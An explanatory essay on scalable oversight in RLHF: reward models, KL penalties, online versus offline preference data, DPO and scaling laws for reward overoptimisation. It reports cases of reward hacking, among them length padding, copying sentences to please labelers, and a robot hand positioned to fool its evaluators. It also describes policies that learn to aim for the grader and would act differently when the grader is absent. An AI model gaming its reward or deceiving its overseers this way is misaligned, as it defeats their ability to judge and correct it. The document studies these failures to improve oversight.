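# Scalable oversight during training: keeping feedback to AI systems true to human values as they are optimised

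## Why feedback can stop matching what people want during training

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard, long or plentiful for people to judge without help. It arises both during training and after release. Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge is sometimes a person, but more often a program that stands in for one, because people cannot read millions of answers.

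Each training update shifts the model towards answers that score highly. A scoring method that agreed with people about the model's early answers can therefore disagree with them about its later ones. Training also tends to widen these disagreements, because it reinforces answers with undeserved high scores just as it reinforces good answers.

### One round of RLHF

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the policy. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because *Training language models to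 follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives figures for it.

OpenAI started with a pretrained language model and first taught it to imitate answers written by hired labelers. The resulting policy produced several answers to each prompt, and labelers ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and each pair gives a preference label, a record of which of two outputs an evaluator judged better. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the RL algorithm shifted the policy towards those that scored well.

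So people take no part in most of the training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used at most 60,000 human comparisons to train a reward model that then scored two million outputs.

A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects the reward model's numbers to the evaluators' choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

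P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal rewards, it predicts a 50% chance that an evaluator will choose either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the predictions. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. This penalises a wrong prediction far more heavily when the model gave it a high probability than when the probability was close to 50%.

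The policy's own objective has two parts:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(current policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the policy it started as. For each answer the current policy writes, we calculate how many times likelier that answer is than it was under the starting policy, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. For an answer that has become 100 times likelier, the logarithm is about 4.6. The number β sets how heavily training penalises moving away from the starting policy.

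According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI project, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler's team removed the penalty and used a classifier of positive sentiment as the score, the policy wrote strings of exclamation marks and repeated words.

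### What happens to an answer nobody has judged

In an invented example, evaluators compare answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer answer in a pair is usually better because short answers leave things out. A reward model could fit these labels by adding one point for every 50 words. It would then predict that a 150-word answer beats a 100-word answer 73% of the time, which roughly matches the evaluators' choices in this example.

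The labels don't determine what score a 600-word answer should get, but the reward model scores it anyway. If the straight line continues, a 600-word answer scores eight points more than a 200-word one, and the formula predicts that people would prefer the longer answer in 99.97% of comparisons. A different reward model, in which quality peaks at 250 words and then declines, would fit the same labels equally well, so training provides no way to tell which of the two it has produced.

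Whether the KL penalty prevents the damage depends on β. As Ziegler and colleagues note, the policy that best satisfies the objective gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the starting policy writes 200-word answers a million times as often as 600-word ones. With β at 1, the eight-point bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 3,000, so short answers still outnumber long ones by about 335 to 1. With β at 0.5, the bonus multiplies the odds by nearly nine million, and long answers outnumber short ones by about 9 to 1. The penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not quality, so a β high enough to block padded answers would also block an equally unusual answer that really was eight points better.

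Real training runs show a milder version of the same drift. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on three sets of comparisons. On one set, human judgments of long-form answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On technical questions, where the starting answers were already near the length limit, 53% remained. The team then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded closeness to a target length. On the long-form set, simulated evaluators preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The simulated evaluators may favour length themselves, as the team acknowledges, which makes the win rates weak evidence about quality but does not affect the 2% figure.

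The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the reference reward is the more trusted judgment it stands in for. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference reward falls, a pattern that experiments with simulated judges have measured. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but badly on new data. Overoptimisation instead comes from optimising too hard for an external signal. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistic that tracks quality well to stop doing so once people start aiming for it.

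The weaknesses in feedback depend on what provides it. In RL from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model judges the outputs, and the policy can learn to exploit that model's blind spots. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or comparison with a known answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They use "reward hacking" for any case in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring without doing what its developers intended.

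### Offline and online feedback

The obvious fix for the 600-word answers is to show evaluators some of them. Ziegler and colleagues called feedback offline if it all concerns the original model's outputs, and online if people keep judging the current policy's outputs during training and the reward model is retrained on their judgements. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction between a dataset collected in advance and labels collected adaptively.

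Researchers do not use the term "offline" consistently. The 2020 summarisation project described its method as offline, but it alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining. Because the batches included the current policy's summaries, the 2019 definition would class this as online feedback at long intervals. InstructGPT was closer to offline. OpenAI could have repeated the whole loop indefinitely, but most of its comparisons came from the earlier policies that had only imitated labelers.

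Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in how often to relabel. Frequent relabelling wastes information in the labels already collected, while infrequent relabelling leaves the policy to optimise against a reward model that is unreliable away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". They also describe how the online loop can preserve the reward model's errors. If the reward model undervalues some kind of answer, the policy stops writing it, so evaluators stop seeing it and can't correct the error.

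### Scalable oversight as a training problem

New judgments take time and money, and scalable oversight originally addressed this problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was that some objectives take too much time or money to evaluate frequently, so a system trained on a limited sample of evaluations may extrapolate badly from them.

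*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates the problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can do that after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that pushes the mess under a rug does well on both. The robot should also throw away candy wrappers but set aside mobile phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would check this, but it could only be done occasionally.

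Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised RL as a framework for studying the problem. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance counts on all of them. In one version, the attempts where it sees the reward are chosen at random, and in another the agent can ask for the reward where it would learn most. The agent could learn from these attempts alone, but very slowly. The aim is to learn faster by working out which easily obtained signals predict the real reward, and under what conditions. A cleaning robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide and visible dirt a rougher one. Hiding a mess breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so a robot that had learned this properly would avoid doing it. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a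 pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts.

RLHF can be seen as an answer to this problem. The first approach on the 2016 list was to train a reward model on the labelled attempts and use it to predict reward for the rest. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this approach to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

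The 2016 formulation assumes that the expensive judgment is correct and merely scarce. Later writers dropped this assumption. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, names two difficulties under scalable oversight: the cost of frequent human evaluation, and behaviour so complex that it is hard to evaluate whatever the budget. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Using scarce evaluations more efficiently does not correct errors like these.

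### Four ways feedback comes apart from values

The judgments may be out of date. The evaluators were right about everything they saw, but the policy now writes something else, as with the 600-word answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why more labels of the old kind do not solve this problem. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is the best available fit for that mix of answers. The first update changes the mix and, in general, the best fit. Even unlimited labels on the old mix would not generally produce the best fit for the new one, provided that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment perfectly, which is hard to doubt.

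Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. I would not expect it to help in the invented example, because no comparison there includes an answer of more than 200 words, so there are no long answers to give more weight to.

The evaluator may be wrong even about fresh outputs. Ziegler's summarisation models were trained with online feedback, so labelers judged current outputs. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The policy trained on the most labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The team guessed that labelers mainly checked for copying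 because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Casper and colleagues describe a starker case, in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it, and more frequent judgments of this kind would only have reinforced the mistake faster.

Errors can also arise when sound judgments are turned into reward. The 2020 summarisation team had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When an improving edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, so the model favoured length more than the people whose choices it was trained on. Bugs can also cause such errors. In one of Ziegler's runs, a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give very low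 ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. Better evaluators would not have prevented either fault, but comparing the reward model's scores with fresh human judgments can expose both.

Finally, the policy may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Even if every score in training were correct, a policy that tries to give helpful answers and one that tries to give whatever the grader rewards would write the same things and earn the same reward, so training would not favour the first. They would behave differently later, when the grader is absent, mistaken or open to influence. Casper and colleagues describe a scenario of this kind, in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the reward mechanism. Wang and colleagues argue that practice with harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat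 its evaluator as separate from the task and something to study in its own right. A model is reward-seeking when its beliefs about the grader determine its behaviour. Detecting this takes tests in which satisfying the grader and doing the intended task call for different behaviour.

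## Comparisons collected before training and during it: from Atari games to chat models

Out-of-date judgments are the easiest of these problems to study by experiment, because researchers can train the same model twice, once on comparisons collected beforehand and once on comparisons collected as it learns, and see which version does better. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots. Later experiments used language models and often replaced human judges with an AI, which makes it harder to tell whether fresh feedback or a different judge caused the difference.

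### Atari games and simulated robots

In the 2017 system, three processes ran at the same time. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent playing a game or moving a robot, and they picked the better clip, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. The system repeatedly refitted a reward predictor to their answers. An RL algorithm trained the agent to earn more reward from the latest version of the predictor.

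Contractors needed three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. The team collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. On all eight robot tasks, the resulting agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results on the games varied more. At Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. At Q*bert, it never learned to finish the first level. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

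People were asked for more comparisons early in training than later. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to half its initial level after two million time steps. For the games, the predictor was trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that the agent's newer behaviour would have enough influence.

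To choose clips, the team trained three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the answers. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each predictor to forecast which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs where the forecasts varied most. This was meant to avoid asking people questions the predictors could already answer. Christiano's team called the method a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better. It can also miss mistakes that all the predictors have learned, because their forecasts will agree.

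The team then repeated the training but collected all the comparisons at the start, and the agents did poorly. Evaluator error can't explain this, because a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score replaced the human evaluators. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

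Christiano's team concluded that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. The likely reason is that a Pong player moving at random misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so its clips would teach a predictor that missing the ball is bad but contain few examples of scoring. Comparisons made later, once the agent could return the ball, would supply more of those examples.

### Weekly comparisons for a chat model

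*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, repeatedly collected comparisons for a chat model of 52 billion parameters. Paid workers talked to the model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Anthropic trained the best policy it could on these choices and had the workers talk to that policy. It then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy, rather than continuing to train the previous ones. It did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, which produced 22,000 new comparisons.

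The team did this because reward models became less reliable as scores rose. In one test, it split its earlier comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two models. Both models gave the policy's answers similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Few of the comparisons involved answers good enough to score that highly, and a better policy could supply more such answers.

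Workers clearly preferred the models trained with the weekly data. Those models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. One policy learned from 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers. The other learned from the same number, split evenly between the initial model's answers, answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and answers from the weekly policies. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The result shows that the newer data was better, but not how much of the gain came from collecting new data each week, because a third of the mixture came from the simpler best-of-16 method.

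The weekly comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the initial model's answers but only 67% of the time on the weekly policies' answers, presumably because both answers in a pair were now quite good. RL also tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team had workers talk to several versions at once. Collecting new comparisons did not correct errors the workers kept making. For example, they often preferred answers containing broken web links, and new comparisons from the same people would favour such answers again.

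Weekly deliveries of comparisons are still normal in 2026. Lambert says a typical contract with a data supplier lasts six weeks, with a new batch each week, and that a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Developers want comparisons of their own model's answers, but in practice they accept answers from the current family of models rather than the exact version in training. The leading developers have not made public how they divide this work between people and AI judges.

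### Direct Preference Optimization

Many teams cannot afford to keep collecting human feedback during training. For this reason, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a model to approximate human feedback in *RLHF Workflow*. They noted that open-source projects were still largely training offline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had made offline training convenient by introducing Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

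DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. The policy that best satisfies it weights each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to recover the reward from the probabilities:

reward(answer) = β × ln(current probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula:

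P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (a − b)))

Here, a is the logarithm of the ratio between answer A's current probability and its probability at the start of training, and b is the same quantity for answer B. DPO adjusts the policy to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. RLHF fits its reward model in the same way, but in DPO the policy itself serves as the reward model, so there is no separate reward model or RL stage.

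Suppose β is 0.1. For the formula to give A a 73% chance of winning, a − b must be 10, which means the odds of the policy writing A rather than B rise about 22,000-fold. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if A is 100 tokens long and B's probability stays the same, making each of A's tokens about 10.5% more likely is enough.

DPO became popular because it was simpler and more stable than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RL algorithm for RLHF, and took less compute. PPO needs a reward model, a stream of newly generated answers and careful tuning, whereas DPO trains on a file of labelled pairs, much as an ordinary classifier does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives similar reasons.

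Rafailov and colleagues found that simplifying did not reduce quality, at least on models of up to six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Later comparisons slightly favoured PPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports that PPO led by about 1% averaged across benchmarks, and by about 10% when it had a highly trusted reward model.

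The drawback is that a DPO policy never gets feedback on its own answers. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may be out of date, but it scores what the current policy writes. Rafailov's team left open how overoptimisation would appear in DPO, and wondered whether a slight late decline in one of their experiments was an example.

### Same labels, different outputs

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether offline and online training give different results when both start from identical labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, they had an 11-billion-parameter model, standing in for human evaluators, relabel four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs, much as in DPO. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge new pairs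 that the policy wrote during training.

Both methods used the same loss function, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. The online policy received no extra labels from the simulated evaluators, and its preference model never changed. Everything it learned about preferences came from the pairs the offline policy already had, so it was not obvious that the online policy should do better.

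Tang and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. Both methods improved and then got worse, the overoptimisation pattern, but the online policies peaked higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful answers than for harmlessness and for data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two chatbots. They then tested five explanations for the difference.

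| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from the online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on the Arena data |
| The offline pairs contain weak answers | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| A separate preference model ranks answers more accurately | Check whether policies that rank better also write better | The preference model did rank better, but ranking skill did not predict writing quality |
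| The loss function causes trouble by pushing losing answers down | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on the Arena data |
| The models are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The most informative test shuffles the saved pairs before offline training. Training on them in their original order gives the same result as the online run. Shuffling keeps every pair but changes when the policy learns from it, so a policy early in training may have to learn from answers it would only write much later. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse. So the answers can come from a slightly different version of the policy, but not from a very different one.

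This also explains why excellent answers made poor training data. The finished online policy wrote much better answers than the starting policy, but the starting policy was unlikely to write similar ones. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. The remaining explanation was therefore that data helps most when it resembles what the policy currently writes.

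Offline training can teach a policy to rank labelled answers correctly without making it write better ones. Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the labelled pairs correctly. Online policies ranked fewer than half correctly, yet wrote better answers. In every run, the winning answers in the dataset became less likely during training, and the drop was largest in the offline runs. The loss function allows this because it only requires the winning answer to become more likely relative to the losing one, so the probability of both can fall. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which the labels don't cover.

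Offline data can sometimes be good enough. On the Arena data, training offline on the winning answers alone worked about as well as training online. When Tang and colleagues used this simpler loss on the other datasets, the shuffled pairs also roughly matched online training, so variety seems to matter more there than exact timing. They also cite work showing that online training has no clear advantage when the answers the reward model rates highest are already similar to those in the dataset. In the earlier example of answer lengths, old labels would be enough if the highest-rated answer were 150 words long, but not if it were 600.

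Developers can also reduce the problem of a fixed dataset by replacing it occasionally. *BPO* (2024) reports that one extra phase of data collection raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. Its method also changed the penalty that limits how far the policy moves, so the new data may not account for the whole gain. By 2025, alternating between generating new pairs and running DPO on them had become a strong standard method in academia and industry, according to *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025).

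### An AI judge for every pair

The online policies in Tang's experiment learned from a preference model that never changed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a general-purpose language model instead. At each training step, the policy generated two answers, the larger model chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. They compared this method with ordinary DPO on human labels collected in advance.

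Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8%, with the rest tied. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. On summaries, the offline policy's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while the online policy's kept rising. The online policy also wrote longer answers, which raters often favour, but its answers scored higher than the offline policy's even at similar lengths.

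The two versions differed in who judged as well as when, since the online labels came from an AI model and the offline labels from people. Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges and found that online labels from these judges worked no better than the offline human labels. When Gemini Pro compared the results, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large judge, 47% with a medium-sized judge, and 36% with a judge the same size as the policy. Human raters saw less difference in that last case, scoring the online version 3.41 out of 5 and the offline version 3.46.

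Some of the large judge's advantage may have come from its greater ability rather than from the timing of its feedback. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked at projects in which a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, wrote the example answers and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, judged. They attributed virtually all the improvement from the RL step to this mismatch. Training a model only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked better. Guo's team did not compare its method with training a model on the large judge's own answers, so its results don't separate the two effects.

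In an experiment that bears more directly on out-of-date judgments, Guo's team replaced the large judge with a fixed reward model. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the original version. The team suggested that the reward model may be less reliable on the new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes. They could have retrained it along the way, but considered this too complicated and expensive.

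### Updating after every 64 prompts

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected comparisons while training a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open-weight model. They used up to 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the system sent two of them to a simulated human chooser. This chooser was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. After each batch, the system updated the policy's own reward model and then the policy.

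The most efficient version also selected which two answers to compare. It added 100 small networks to the reward model, each giving its own estimate, and picked the pair for which the networks' predictions of the winner varied most. The 2017 method chose clips by disagreement in the same way, but with three predictors. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would give the reward model almost no information, so the system selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

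With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The offline baseline was ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model, which Tang and colleagues would have classed as online. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes on top of any benefit from training on the policy's own outputs. It comes from collecting new judgments during training, choosing better questions to ask the labellers, and changing the training algorithm.

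The paper also gives a much larger figure, a projected 1,000-fold saving in labels. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extended them until a million labels for the new method matched a billion for offline RLHF. The projection depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times more labels than the experiments used.

Frequent updates made earlier online methods collapse after a period of improvement. In these methods, an answer's training signal is its predicted chance of beating the other answer in its pair, minus one half, so if one answer gets +0.2, the other gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, so that training raises the probabilities of sampled answers slightly more than it lowers them. This prevented the collapse without slowing the learning. They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, with no reward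 model, as Guo's team had done. This worked somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their main method.

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to look for disagreement between the reward model and the policy. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, sample several answers to a prompt and put the policy's log-probabilities and the reward model's scores on a common scale. They send people the answers where the two differ most, then use the feedback to retrain both models. In one of their examples, a reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. Neither model had training data on environmental harm, but the policy gave the answer a low probability, so the mismatch exposed the error. If the policy had also given it a high probability, the method would not have selected it for review.

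How well the Gemma results would carry over to people depends partly on how quickly people can supply labels. Twenty thousand labels in batches of 64 require about 312 rounds of updates, or six years at the weekly pace of Anthropic's 2022 project. The simulated chooser answers immediately, but human evaluators would have to return each batch within hours or minutes, which is easier in a product with many live users.

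The simulated chooser also graded the finished models, so a high win rate means the policy learned the chooser's preferences, including any mistaken ones. In this experiment, a policy that learned to exploit the chooser's mistakes would have looked like one that learned faster.

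## How far a reward model can be optimised: experiments with a simulated judge

Measuring overoptimisation requires checking the reference reward at every stage of many training runs, which would be very expensive if people had to supply it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people, so they could check the reference reward as often as they liked.

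### The gold model and the two laws

The team treated the scores of InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model, whose scores did not affect the optimisation.

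The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but a larger n means more optimisation. The KL divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The other method was RL, mostly without a KL penalty.

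Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fitted the gold model's average score:

best of n: reference reward = d × (a − b × d)

RL: reference reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The starting policy scores zero, and a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first formula gives these values:

| Answers sampled | d | Reference reward |
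|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Sampling six answers gives three-quarters of the largest possible gain. Beyond about 150, further sampling makes the result worse, and at 24 million it is no better than taking the policy's first answer. The proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in line with d, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress.

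The RL formula gives a curve of the same shape, but it falls more slowly after the peak. The reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues say the RL formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because RL moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

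The team chose both formulas by trying different curves, which makes a good fit less impressive. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten answers. Out of 100, its highest-scoring answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

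### Why the reference reward falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline on its own. Suppose the proxy's score is the reference reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. High scores then come partly from quality and partly from lucky noise, so an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in reference reward. The proxy score overstates the gain, but the reference reward still rises with more optimisation.

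Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers, such as the 600-word ones in the earlier example, that are unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their formulas, b mainly reflects this problem, while random error lowers a.

As proxies got larger, b fell smoothly across the whole range of sizes. In the RL experiments, the value of a hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly made the decline later and gentler. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons was no better than training once, but using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

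Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak reference reward at almost the same distance from where they started, although the larger one gained less because it started out better. The KL penalty did not raise the peak. It had the same effect as stopping early, because the reference reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

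Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers from the starting policy. The highest reference reward a proxy could deliver grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

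That is very slow growth. If the curve continued, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well and would imply 150 million. In their mathematical model, the distance a policy can usefully move, measured as KL divergence, also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They did not test comparisons collected during training.

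### Accuracy on the data is no protection

Checking that the reward model predicts held-out preferences accurately is not enough to avoid these problems. The check weights each kind of answer by how often it appears in the data, while optimisation pushes towards whichever answers score highest, however rare they are.

Suppose the proxy gives its top score to a kind of bad answer that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 samples. A test on 1,000 comparisons would probably include no such answers, so the proxy could pass with near-perfect accuracy. Best-of-10 sampling would pick such an answer about 0.1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 sampling would do so 63% of the time.

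Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a policy close to the best possible one. However, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can still produce a very bad policy. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

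The choice of test data matters too. During RL, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers can mislead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports one such case, in which reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, tended to produce less improvement in the policies trained on them.

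### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Policies trained with DPO overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

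With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as policies moved further from the starting point. When the penalty was weak, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO. Gao's RL formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a best-of-n-style curve, so the data can't show which describes DPO better.

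A small example from the paper shows how this can happen without a proxy to exploit. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking it below. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them a 50% chance achieves this, but so does one that almost always writes the third answer, which nobody has judged, and writes the other two equally rarely. Real datasets leave all but a tiny fraction of possible answers unjudged.

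The policy's accuracy at ranking labelled pairs was again a poor guide to its win rate. Among models of the same size, the two had no visible relationship.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate how much it helps to label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final reference reward is b × d × ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. New rounds would not recover the reward lost to random error.

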